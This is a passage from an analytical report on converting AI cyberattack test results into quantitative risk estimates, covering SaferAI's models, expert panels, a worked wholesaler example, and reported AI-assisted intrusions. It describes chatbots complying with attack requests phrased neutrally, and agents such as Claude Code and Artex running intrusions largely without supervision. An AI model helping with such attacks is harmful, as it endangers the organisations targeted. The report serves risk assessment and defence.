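8. The main outcome the tester chose beforehand, and how many other outcomes, harnesses and prompts the tester tried.

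## Turning a measured success rate into a risk estimate

To use a success rate in a risk estimate, an analyst has to decide which part of the estimate it should change, by how much, and what to assume about everything the test didn't measure.

The most detailed public attempt to turn a measured success rate into a risk estimate comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies SaferAI's method to nine kinds of attack. There is little to compare it with. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from an expert workshop, finds only a small number of publications on methods for modelling the risks that AI adds.

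### How SaferAI builds a risk model

The researchers first listed combinations of attacker, target and method of attack. They dropped those that were unrealistic, nearly identical to others, or unlikely to change much with AI. The remaining nine range from an amateur redirecting a company's invoice payments to a state agency stealing missile designs.

SaferAI divides the number of attempts in the formula for expected annual loss into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes, so each scenario has four factors. To estimate the chance of success, SaferAI splits the attack into steps from the ATT&CK catalogue and assumes that the attacker must complete every one.

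Murray and colleagues then estimate the baseline without AI. The example they publish in full concerns ransomware gangs of about ten people that break into firms with 75 to 250 employees through flaws in internet-facing systems. Nobody publishes a count of such gangs, so they narrow down a larger number. They assume that 700 groups rent ransomware from its developers, that 200 of these are about the right size, and that 80 of the 200 attack firms of this kind. They estimate that 32 of the 80 both steal and encrypt data, and that about 10 of those 32 get in by exploiting flaws.

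There is even less data on attempts, because gangs don't report their failures. The researchers made three estimates of how many attacks a gang attempts per year: 150 based on how much work ten people can do, 350 based on the number of known successes, and 400 based on how often a gang needs to be paid. They settled on 200. The attack has nine steps that can fail, each with a 50% to 90% chance of success, which gives the whole attack a 6.4% chance. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, including the average ransom. For 10 gangs, the baseline is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year across all victims.

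The estimated number of attempts depends on the assumed success rate. The researchers got 350 attempts by dividing the known successes by an assumed 10% chance of success. Their own later figure of 6.4% would have given about 550. Records of successful attacks help in estimating the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success, but are of very little help in estimating either number alone. A company has the same problem when it knows how often similar firms suffer an incident but not how many attacks failed for each incident.

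To connect the factors to AI test results, Murray and colleagues used two public sets of tasks: Cybench, which has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that people reported for a reward. They ranked the Cybench tasks by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench had no reliable measure of difficulty, so they had language models rank its tasks and an expert check part of the ranking.

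They then converted each model's score into a position in the difficulty ranking. The best BountyBench result they had was five solved tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, counting from the easiest. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so they treated the model as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. This makes the calculation manageable, but it misrepresents the model, which had solved only two of the 14 easiest tasks and three much harder ones.

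### Nine experts and a simulation

There is no data on how a benchmark score changes the number of ransomware gangs or their chance of success, so the researchers used expert elicitation. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. The specialists were asked to imagine that attackers had a model able to solve a particular task and all the easier ones, then estimate each factor. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range.

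The experts answered separately, discussed their reasons in an online workshop, then answered separately again. This is a version of the Delphi method, which lets experts learn from each other without having to agree. The process is slow because each expert had to make 50 such estimates for one scenario, covering five tasks for each of ten factors. The human panel therefore covered only ransomware against smaller firms. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists.

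Monte Carlo simulation combines the experts' answers. In each of 100,000 rounds, a computer picks a random value for every factor, choosing values near an expert's best guess more often than extreme ones, and calculates the annual damage from them. The results show which totals are common and which are rare. Each round uses only one expert's estimates, so if an expert is pessimistic about everything, those high figures stay together.

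### What the models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI, and higher still with an imagined model that could solve all the benchmark tasks in use. The invoice scam showed the largest relative increase with the AI of 2025. The researchers had excluded scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference, so the seven-of-nine result doesn't show that AI helps with the same share of all cyberattacks.

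In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and state espionage, the AI of 2025 appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts' rationale was that unreliable AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges. Cutting off the top of a baseline range that stretches far upwards lowers the average even when the best guess stays the same, so part of the apparent reduction came from how uncertainty was expressed.

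The results for ransomware against smaller firms are very uncertain. Based on the simulated experts' estimates, the most likely annual damage with the AI of 2025 was $103 million, but the 90% range ran from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, a factor of about 200. For the imagined model, the most likely figure was $196 million, with a range of $30 million to $2.9 billion.

The $103 million and the $102 million baseline aren't directly comparable, so their closeness doesn't show that AI had no effect. The baseline is the product of single best guesses, while the $103 million is the most common result of a simulation. When a few simulated results are very large, the average is far above the most common one.

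The human experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, and the disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a quantity has no upper limit. But the experts also had real differences about how criminals behave:

- **Number of attackers.** Some thought AI would let new groups enter the business. Others replied that the hardest part is being accepted by a ransomware developer, and that LockBit, once the most active, had asked for a deposit of one bitcoin.
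- **Attempts per attacker.** AI could do much of the slow technical work, but a gang might not want the attention that more attacks would bring.
- **Chance of being paid.** The experts had to judge from a model's puzzle-solving whether it would also be good at negotiating a ransom, and many felt they couldn't.

A better hacking test would not resolve the first two disagreements, because they are about what criminals want and whom they trust. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study of malicious programs that spread by themselves, deals with this by estimating attackers' capability and willingness separately. Expert opinions go out of date too, which is another weakness of elicitation. For example, GovAI ran the study's pilot survey of experts in 2025, before the release of Claude Mythos.

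The invented wholesaler chose to test the step of gaining administrator rights. Murray and colleagues put the baseline chance of success at this step at 70%, with a range from 25% to 90%. Some experts expected AI to add little because success depends mainly on how the victim has set up its machines. Others thought most smaller firms set up their machines so badly that a model would succeed. The wholesaler can partly settle this disagreement for its own case by testing copies of its machines.

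### How far to trust the figures

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, and never more than 15% away. Their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. Because the risk model multiplies its factors, the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated panel's. The simulated experts also sometimes estimated that attackers would benefit less from a language model that could solve a harder task, which makes no sense when that model can also solve all the easier tasks.

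*Scalable Delphi* (2026) compared the predictions of simulated expert panels with the published success rates of AI agents on security tasks, and found correlations of 0.87 to 0.95. This is good evidence that simulated experts can predict test scores, but much weaker evidence that they can predict how many criminals will launch attacks, where they differed most from the human panel.

The human experts' estimates had problems too. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Experts who judged their own uncertainty well should have given wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average. The correlation between the two was 0.8 for one expert but only 0.08 for another.

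The choice of benchmarks may matter more than any of this. The modellers, replying to critics of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about the risk models, call their reliance on two benchmarks "probably the main limitation" and plan to add cyber ranges and records of real incidents. One critic would rather describe an AI model to experts in detail and ask them directly for the chance that an attacker completes each step. Experts could then use everything they know about the AI model, but they would have to repeat the exercise for each new release. An estimate tied to benchmark scores can be reused, as long as the scores still distinguish between AI models.

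Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures for now. They think the risk models are more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which risks deserve attention first. The models also assume that attackers can get round any safeguards and that defenders don't improve their defences in response to AI, and both assumptions raise the estimates.

Even rough numbers are easier to test than words. Murray and colleagues point out in their companion paper on the method that a prediction of "significantly" more damage is hard to prove wrong. If a risk model predicts ten times the damage and losses stay flat, its makers know they have to revise it.

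### Bayesian networks and the methods companies already use

Jackson and colleagues address the related problem of how developers and governments should decide that a model's cyber risk has become intolerable. They found that most developers' thresholds rely on undefined words such as "meaningful" or treat risk as binary. A few contain numbers, such as the developer Magic's, which include a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks.

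They recommend using Bayesian networks to measure how close a language model is to a risk threshold, but don't propose a threshold of their own. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each point stands for something uncertain, such as the quality of AI-written phishing emails or the volume of phishing. Arrows show which things affect which, and each point has a set of probabilities that depends on the points leading to it. SaferAI's risk models are simple networks of this kind.

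The main advantage of a Bayesian network is that new evidence about one quantity updates the estimates of all the others, including those earlier in the chain. Suppose that a third of the intruders on a company's machines use a language model and gain administrator rights 80% of the time, while the rest succeed 50% of the time. If staff discover an intruder with those rights, the chance that this intruder used a model rises from 33% to 44%, which is (⅓ × 0.8) ÷ (⅓ × 0.8 + ⅔ × 0.5). A network does this calculation for dozens of connected quantities at once. Researchers can also use it to find which input affects the final risk most, which helps them decide what to study next.

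However, someone has to maintain the network and redraw its arrows when attackers change their methods. Jackson and colleagues also warn that industry reports, a major source of data, may exaggerate the threats that sell security products. They suggest testing a network by giving it only the data from before a known incident and checking whether it predicts the incident. A developer or government might find this work worthwhile, but a company with one scenario and four steps can use a spreadsheet.

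Most companies that assess cyber risk already have a method, and a test result has to fit into it. Two common methods are FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), which expresses risk in money, and NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30). Both have a counterpart to each term in the formula for expected annual loss.

| Term in the formula | Name in FAIR | Nearest equivalent in NIST SP 800-30 |
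|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Threat event frequency | Likelihood that someone starts an attack |
| Chance that one succeeds | Vulnerability | Likelihood that the attack then causes harm |
| Loss when it does | Loss magnitude | Level of impact |

FAIR suits a measured success rate because its users normally enter ranges of numbers and run a Monte Carlo simulation. NIST's guide also allows numbers, but many organisations use its five-level scales, from "very low" to "very high". On its 100-point version, "very low" covers scores from 0 to 4. If a company reads these scores as percentages, an attack whose chance of success rises from 1.2% to 1.9% stays in the lowest level, even though the expected loss has risen by about 60%. A company that uses the five levels should multiply the numbers first and then choose the level.

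### The wholesaler's estimate

The wholesaler can now use its own test result in the formula. Every number in this example is made up. The wholesaler's managers estimate that it faces 12 serious ransomware attempts a year and that a successful one would cost $1.5 million. They also estimate how likely an attacker without a language model is to complete each step.

| Step | Made-up chance of success |
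|---|---|
| Getting in | 0.10 |
| Gaining administrator rights | 0.5 |
| Reaching important servers | 0.6 |
| Doing damage before being stopped | 0.4 |

The chance that an attempt succeeds is 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 1.2%. The expected annual loss is 12 × 0.012 × $1.5 million = $216,000.

The managers should compare this estimate with the incident rate at similar firms. Twelve attempts a year, each with a 1.2% chance of success, mean about one incident every seven years. If their insurer's records suggested one every twenty years, the estimate would be almost three times too high, and they should correct it before adding the effect of AI.

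Suppose the existing tool gains administrator rights in 30% of its lab runs and the agent in 90%. The managers agreed before the test to raise their estimate by half the difference, so it rises by 30 percentage points, from 0.5 to 0.8. The table shows how the expected loss changes as they add further assumptions.

| Made-up assumption | Attempts per year | Chance per attempt | Expected annual loss |
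|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker uses such a model | 12 | 1.20% | $216,000 |
| Every attacker uses one | 12 | 1.92% | $345,600 |
| A third of attackers use one | 12 | 1.44% | $259,200 |
| A third use one, and attempts double | 24 | 1.44% | $518,400 |
| The same, but faster patching halves the chance of getting in | 24 | 0.72% | $259,200 |

The second row applies the test result to every attacker, which is right only if they have all adopted such a model. In the third row, two-thirds of attackers still have a 1.2% chance and one-third have a 1.92% chance, which averages 1.44%. The measured improvement then adds only $43,200 to the original estimate.

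In the fourth row, cheaper attacks double the number of attempts, which adds another $259,200. The managers spent their whole testing budget on the step that raised the estimate by 20%, but the doubling is a guess, and more lab runs would not help them check it. If attempts stay at 12, the estimated loss is half as large. In SaferAI's models, the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest source of change, though the wholesaler's figure also includes attempts by new attackers, which SaferAI counts separately.

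The fourth row is also based on the unstated assumption that the share of attempts using a model stays at a third. If all 12 extra attempts came from attackers with a model, 16 of the 24 would use one, and the expected loss would be $604,800. But newcomers who depend on a model may be worse than established gangs at the other three steps, which would lower the figure.

Faster patching halves the expected loss in every row, because every attack in this scenario must first break in. The managers can work out that proportion without knowing how many attackers use AI, but they need that number to calculate the saving in dollars.

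### Using ranges

A figure such as $518,400 looks far more precise than the guesses behind it. The managers can replace each guess with a low, middle and high value, where they think there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the low one and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. These numbers are also made up, and the middle values are the guesses used to calculate the $518,400.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
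|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 8 | 24 | 72 |
| Getting in | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Gaining administrator rights (average attacker) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Reaching important servers | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Doing damage before being stopped | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Loss per incident | $0.5 million | $1.5 million | $4.5 million |

The range for administrator rights allows for uncertainty about how many attackers use a model. The value is 0.50 if none do and 0.72 if nearly three-quarters do.

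Multiplying all the low values gives $9,000 a year, and multiplying all the high ones gives about $30 million. Either extreme is very unlikely if the managers' errors are unrelated, because some guesses will be too high and others too low. A Monte Carlo simulation accounts for this. If it draws each factor from a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, 90% of the results fall between about $78,000 and $3.4 million.

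The simulated results average about $1 million, nearly twice the $518,400 from multiplying the middle values, because a few very large results raise the average. An expected loss is an average, so the managers should report the $1 million. Murray and colleagues make a similar point about experts' estimates. Experts tend to give the value they think most likely, and multiplying those values together doesn't give the most likely total or the average.

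The simulation also shows where better information would help. Knowing the exact chance that an average attacker gains administrator rights would hardly change the range, but knowing the exact number of attempts would narrow it to between $111,000 and $2.4 million. More data on the cost of an incident would help just as much, and the company can get some of that data from its own accounts.

This range describes uncertainty about the yearly average, and the loss in any one year will vary much more. With 24 attempts a year, each with a 1.44% chance of success, the wholesaler has about a 29% chance of at least one successful attack in a given year. Managers deciding how much cash to keep in reserve may find that probability more useful than the average.

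### Checking whether the steps are independent

Multiplying the four chances gives the right answer only if each one is the chance of success for attackers who completed the previous steps. The 0.6 for reaching the servers has to be the success rate of intruders who already have administrator rights. If the managers use the average for all attackers, they are assuming that success at one step is unrelated to success at the next.

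That is unlikely, since a skilled gang tends to do better at everything. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that half of the wholesaler's attackers are skilled and half not.

| Step | Skilled | Unskilled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Gaining administrator rights | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Reaching important servers | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Doing damage before being stopped | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
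| Whole attack | 6.91% | 0.05% | 3.48% |

The averages for the four steps are the same as in the original estimate, but the average chance of completing the whole attack is 3.48% instead of 1.2%, so the expected loss without AI is $626,400 instead of $216,000. This error is larger than any effect of AI in the wholesaler's example.

Murray and colleagues told their experts to assume that the attacker had completed the previous step. To correct their estimate, the wholesaler's managers should make the same assumption and ask, for example, what share of intruders with administrator rights would reach the servers. In this example the correct answers for the four steps would be 0.10, 0.68, 0.86 and 0.59, which multiply to 3.48%. If the managers can't answer these questions, they can try a few plausible mixtures of attackers, as here, and see how much the total changes.

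AI can also link the steps, because a model that is good at gaining administrator rights may help an intruder reach the servers too. The managers raised only the chance of success at the second step because they tested only that step. If the model also raised the chance at the third step from 0.6 to 0.8, and a third of attackers used it, the expected loss from the original 12 attempts would be $297,600 instead of $259,200. The managers could check this in a lab with several connected machines by letting the agent continue after it gains administrator rights.

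The managers' errors may be linked too. The simulation assumed that overestimating one factor didn't make overestimating another more likely. But if the same pessimistic person made all the guesses, they may all be too high. In the extreme case where all the errors go the same way, the 90% range really does run from $9,000 to $30 million. Asking different people to estimate different factors makes this less likely, as does checking the result against how often similar firms suffer an incident.

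## Why a result may not carry over to real attacks

The wholesaler's managers halved their agent's lead over the existing tool before using that figure, as a rough allowance for defenders who might interrupt a real attack. Labs differ from real attacks in many other ways, some of which make attackers look weaker than they are. The right discount also varies by company, because external validity depends on where the result is applied. A test on an unmonitored network may be a good guide for a company with no security team but a poor one for a bank that monitors its systems day and night.

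The table gives the usual direction of each error when a company puts a test result straight into its risk estimate.

| Difference between the test and real attacks | Estimated risk is usually |
|---|---|
| No defenders react | Too high |
| The network is simpler than a real one | Too high or too low |
| The agent has one narrow goal | Too high, with exceptions |
| Safeguards are off | Too high for attackers who rely on public services |
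| Many attackers don't use the model | Too high |
| The tested step was never the bottleneck | Too high |
| Defenders use AI too | Too high |
| Attackers have a better harness, a bigger budget or a skilled person steering | Too low |

### Where tests make attacks look too easy

AISI points out that models on its ranges are not penalised for actions that would trigger security alerts. The risk of being detected can greatly reduce the success rate of a long attack. The newer version of Claude Mythos Preview finished the 32 steps of The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. If defenders had a 1% chance of stopping it at each step, its success rate would fall from 60% to about 43% (0.6 × 0.99³²). A 3% chance would reduce it to about 23%, and a 10% chance to about 2%. An agent instructed to avoid detection might do better.

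Companies differ widely in how likely they are to notice an attack by an AI agent. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC finds the agent tools criminals now use noisy and easy to detect. But when AISI ran AI agents against a copy of its own systems, one basic commercial alerting product flagged none of their activity as a security event. A company that relies on a similar product has little or no reason to lower its risk estimate because an experiment had no defenders.

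Some researchers are trying to include defenders in their tests. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes contests in which agents attack and defend at the same time and must keep their own services running. That last requirement is realistic, and without it a defender could stop any attack by switching everything off.

A narrow goal also tends to make an attack look easier, because a test ends when the agent recovers a password or a file, while a criminal still has to turn access into money. But it can understate the risk from an intruder who would settle for anything valuable, since an agent that finds payroll records but not its assigned target still fails the test.

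Switching off a model's safeguards is a fairly weak reason to doubt that a result carries over, because the test is still realistic for attackers who use open models. The NCSC attributes the low cost of current attacks largely to freely available hacking frameworks, combined with cheap open models or access to commercial models resold illegally.

Defenders' use of AI is harder to account for. If a model doubles an intruder's chance of success, but the company uses the same model to find and fix half of its weaknesses, the two effects may roughly cancel. AI can already help find weaknesses, though this reduces risk only once someone fixes them. Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications* describes hackathons in which AI systems helped government teams produce 407 security findings in public government code, some of which could have let an attacker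 bypass a login.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks defenders will find automation harder than attackers do. Martin (2026) summarises the argument in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal when an exploit works, but a defender's agent often can't tell whether it has made anything safer. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, whereas a bad patch can take down the system it was meant to protect, so a person has to approve each change. The NCSC nevertheless expects defenders to keep a structural advantage, because they own the network and can change it. Both views can be right if defenders need years of investment to use that advantage while attackers need only download a tool.

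A simplified network can make an attack look easier or harder than it would be on a real one. Zero Energy had few weaknesses, which made it harder to attack, but also little to search through, which made it easier. Security tests in the summer of 2026 provided an accidental comparison when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems. Martin reports that most got in by basic means, including reusing exposed login details, so in that respect those systems were easier targets than Zero Energy. But only successful break-ins came to light, so these cases don't show how many real systems would have kept the models out.

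### Where tests make attacks look too hard

Criminals can use a different harness from the tester's. Forescout, a security company, first used chat prompts to test whether someone with limited experience could use AI to find and exploit software flaws. A year later, it tested the same thing with models working as agents, with a command shell and analysis tools. Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?* reports that some public models could now do this without elaborate prompting, though only a few handled the harder tasks well. Both the models and the harness had improved, so Forescout's comparison can't show how much each contributed.

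Experiments can also understate what real attackers could do by limiting the model's budget or leaving out human operators. AISI's models were still making progress when they reached its limit of 100 million tokens. In Yu's trial, most of the experienced testers got into an internal network with the help of an agent that had failed to do so alone.

There is no reason to expect the errors in the two directions to cancel out. A better harness raises an attack's chance of success against every company, while a security team lowers it only for a company that has one.

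### Lukošiūtė and Swanda's argument

Lukošiūtė and Swanda give a general argument against treating a test score as a measure of risk. A tester identifies a hazard by choosing a task, then runs it to learn whether the model is reliable enough for attackers to use. Reliability is only part of what determines how often attackers will misuse a model. The score doesn't measure whether they will adopt it or how much harm they will do with it.

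Attackers will probably adopt a tool if it cuts costs, lets them attack many victims at once, requires little expertise or helps them avoid detection. The harm depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and whether it brings in new attackers.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda use adversarial examples to show that researchers can misjudge for years whether their results carry over to real attacks. Adversarial examples are inputs, such as images, with small alterations that fool a machine-learning system. The 2013 paper that drew attention to them has more than 18,000 citations, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda know of no documented case in which a criminal used the mathematical technique that most of this research studies to cause harm in a working system. People who wanted to fool a camera did simpler things, like wearing a mask.

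The paper's own experiment concerns attackers who use a chatbot as an assistant. Each of its 100 requests had two versions, one that revealed the malicious purpose and one that left it out, as a real attacker might. The experiment also included blunt requests from HarmBench, an existing set of harmful prompts.

| Measure | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied with blunt HarmBench requests | 8% | 13% | 34% |
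| Complied when the purpose was clear | 64% | 68% | 81% |
| Complied with neutral wording | 93% | 99% | 90% |
| Answered the neutral version correctly | 55% | 52% | 33% |

Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk moderate, even though the bottom two rows show that the models almost always helped and were right about half the time. The help made attackers somewhat faster, but it didn't cut their costs much or let them attack many more victims. Using it also required existing knowledge, so complete novices still couldn't carry out a whole attack.

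The logic is sound, and the phishing figures for 2023 are consistent with it. The verdict of "moderate" has less support, because Lukošiūtė and Swanda measured compliance and accuracy but judged adoption and harm by reasoning alone. They also gave no number of attacks or amount of damage that could prove them wrong. In both of their historical examples, a feared capability did not lead to a visible rise in attacks. A fair test of the argument would also include capabilities that did lead to one.

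A result about chatbots may not carry over to agents that run attacks themselves. Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote in 2025 that it might be fairly easy to automate what ransomware gangs do after breaking in, and that open-source tools for this would increase the risk considerably. By November 2026, the FBI was warning that both criminals and state-backed groups were using Artex, an open-source AI hacking platform. Artex isn't specifically a ransomware tool, but it meets three of their conditions for adoption because it is cheap to run, works at scale and is available to anyone. Their method therefore helped identify the right danger, even though their conclusion about chatbots soon stopped being a good guide to AI misuse in general.

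Their fourth condition, avoiding detection, seems to have mattered less, since criminals adopted these tools even though they are noisy. This may be because an intruder who is caught can easily try many other companies. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes an NCSC forecast that by 2028 attackers will worry less about losing access to a system because that access will be so easy to replace.

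### Broad tests as an early warning

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also set out an objection to their own view, which is that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities attackers will adopt, and a change in technology can suddenly make an unattractive one useful. According to this objection, researchers should test broadly. Models have to be able to do something before attackers can use them for it, so a rising score gives defenders time to prepare.

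They reply that their list of factors is certainly incomplete, but that researchers have limited time and must choose somehow, especially if they also want to build defences. They add that anyone who raises this objection is questioning how to match research to real risks, and accepts that researchers should try.

That answers the practical half of the objection but doesn't help with the unpredictability, because a researcher who ranks tests by expected adoption will skip tests of whatever is adopted unexpectedly. AISI advises a whole country and has the resources to run many tests that turn out not to matter. The wholesaler can run only one or two, so it has to guess what will be adopted and accept that it may be wrong.

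An early warning is also much more useful if it indicates how long after a lab result real attacks are likely to follow. Attackers had apparently made no serious use of adversarial examples more than a decade after researchers described them. With hacking agents, the delay seems to have been months. The models that RAND tested in the spring of 2026 could carry out whole attacks in a lab, and the NCSC says AI-assisted attacks began rising in September. Because these delays differ so much, a company can't use a test score to predict when real attacks will start.

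### How quickly a null result went out of date

RAND's trial with 2025 chatbots found mostly insignificant uplift, and almost nobody completed the harder challenges. Sperisen and colleagues then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Their prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process froze. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

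The original trial measured what people could do in eight hours with the chatbots of August 2025, and that finding still holds. But the inference that attackers below expert level couldn't carry out such attacks with AI is now out of date. The retest came out four weeks after the trial, so a company that had based its annual risk assessment on the trial soon needed to redo the assessment.

The retest used newer models and ran them as agents instead of chatbots, so its result could be due to either change. To separate the two, someone could run the 2025 models as agents on the same challenges. If they also succeeded, the danger already existed during the trial, which missed it by testing the models as chatbots. If they failed, the retest's different result came from the newer models.

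Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices will be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already. This goes beyond what their experiment tested, because the challenges had no active defenders and the agents were run by researchers rather than novices. A novice might give up when something froze. The retest overturned a reassuring result, but it has the same external validity problems as any other capture-the-flag test.

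A finding that models fail at long attacks can go out of date suddenly, even if models improve gradually. Suppose an attack has ten steps and a model succeeds at each 70% of the time. It completes the attack in 2.8% of attempts (0.7¹⁰), so a tester who makes ten attempts will most likely see none succeed. If the success rate per step rises to 95%, the model completes the attack in 60% of attempts. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports a change of this kind on the company's private challenges, some of which no model could previously solve within the test limits.

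Estimates of how fast models are improving give a rough idea of how long to trust a null result, but these estimates have needed revision. In February 2026, AISI put the doubling time for the length of hacking tasks at 4.7 months, down from the 8 months it had estimated three months earlier, according to Help Net Security. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research, which worked with ten security professionals and put the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months.

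If the length of task that the best models can complete has kept doubling every 4.7 to 8 months since August 2025, 16 months ago, they could now complete tasks between 4 times (2^(16/8)) and 11 times (2^(16/4.7)) as long as they could at the time of RAND's trial. This is an extrapolation, but even the low figure is enough to make a null result from that summer out of date. A successful result stays valid for longer because models rarely lose an ability, although defenders can fix the weakness that the model used.

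### What attackers have used models for

The best public data on attackers' adoption of language models come from Anthropic, a developer that could see the attackers' requests. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched each account's activity to the ATT&CK catalogue.

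| Use of the model | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing tools, mostly malware | 69% |
| Hiding malicious code | 64.7% |
| Gaining extra rights, and the final damaging stage | 22.5% |
| Spreading from one machine to others | 6.5% |

Most of these attackers used the model to prepare, and far fewer used it inside a victim's network. The wholesaler's managers tested a step inside the network, gaining administrator rights, and one of their scenarios assumed that a third of attackers would use a model for it. If instead a third use a model for any purpose, and 22.5% of those use it for this step, then only 7.5% of all attackers benefit at this step. The test result then adds about $9,700 to the expected annual loss instead of $43,200.

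That correction may already be too large. Guru and colleagues scored each account for how much AI had increased the danger it posed, and the share with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Attackers used the model more to look up accounts on a victim's network and less for phishing and developing tools. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise in scores.

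The sample contains only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in enough detail. It excludes everyone who used an open-weight model or another company's service, and it ends in March 2026, six months before the NCSC noticed more AI-assisted attacks. The figures are good evidence of what one developer's detected attackers did in that year, but much weaker evidence of what the wholesaler's attackers will do next year.

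### What a documented intrusion proves

An espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 shows that success in a lab can carry over to real networks. According to Guru and colleagues, the group responsible, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools, and the agent explored networks, collected login details and moved between systems largely without supervision. People set the strategy and directed the final theft of data.

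The group used 30 techniques from the catalogue, and dozens of attackers with medium scores each used about as many. Guru and colleagues attribute the group's unusual danger to the harness, which let the agent link the techniques into a whole attack. A tester who checked the techniques one at a time would have missed this.

In October 2026, an attack disrupted the European Commission, and a spokesperson confirmed that the Commission had detected an "AI-generated cybercampaign" (Cameron, 2026, *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack*). The attack reportedly affected payroll, leave requests and other personnel systems for more than ten days (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). POLITICO had reported that the EU's cybersecurity service identified the tool as Artex. Investigators found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data and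 knew of no ransom demand. The Commission took several services offline as a precaution, and no hacking test would have measured the part of the disruption this caused.

These cases show that agents can succeed in real networks. They don't show how often, because calculating a success rate also requires the number of failed attempts. For example, five break-ins would be a 50% success rate if GTG-1002 tried ten targets, but 0.1% if it tried five thousand.

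A company also cannot estimate how common such attacks are by counting the known cases. Ten public cases would mean about 20 attacks if investigators recognise half of all AI-run attacks, but about 500 if they recognise one in fifty. Anthropic could recognise GTG-1002's use of AI because the model ran on Anthropic's own service. When a criminal runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no developer can see how it is used, and the victim may see nothing to distinguish the attack from a person's work. The count can also be too high, because a victim or a security company may blame AI for an attack in which it played a small part.

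A documented intrusion is therefore best used to show that AI-run attacks are possible. An organisation that had left them off its list of scenarios should add them, but it needs other evidence to estimate their probability.

### Record numbers of patches and a late rise in attacks

If models had made software flaws much easier to find, one would expect both more patches and more attacks, but the patches came first. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, describes major companies fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand in one month. When the report appeared on 3 November 2026, experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation, but Horne warned of a "real prospect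 of an unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months.

Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Organisations in several sectors had described incidents involving agent tools designed for authorised security testing. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new.

The two statements can both be true. If criminals who already attacked companies by hand switch to agents, AI-assisted attacks rise while the total stays the same. The NCSC published no figure for its "marked rise", so the increase could be from a handful of cases to a few dozen. Some of the rise might come from investigators learning to recognise the traces a tool like Artex leaves.

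In early 2024, the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume of attacks over the next two years, and in 2025 it made a similar forecast about their frequency and intensity. The NCSC did not estimate the size of either increase, so even a small one would have made either forecast correct.

### Why attacks lagged behind the tests

At least four things could explain the gap between impressive test results and a modest or late rise in attacks, and each leads to different expectations about what happens next.

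| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Delay: attackers need time to adopt new tools | Attacks keep rising, and AI's share of them grows |
| Under-detection: the attacks are happening unnoticed | Searches of old logs turn up many missed intrusions |
| Other bottlenecks: hacking was not what limited attackers | Break-ins rise, but ransom payments and other losses don't |
| Better defence: AI has helped defenders as much | Attempts rise but successes don't, mainly at companies that patch quickly |

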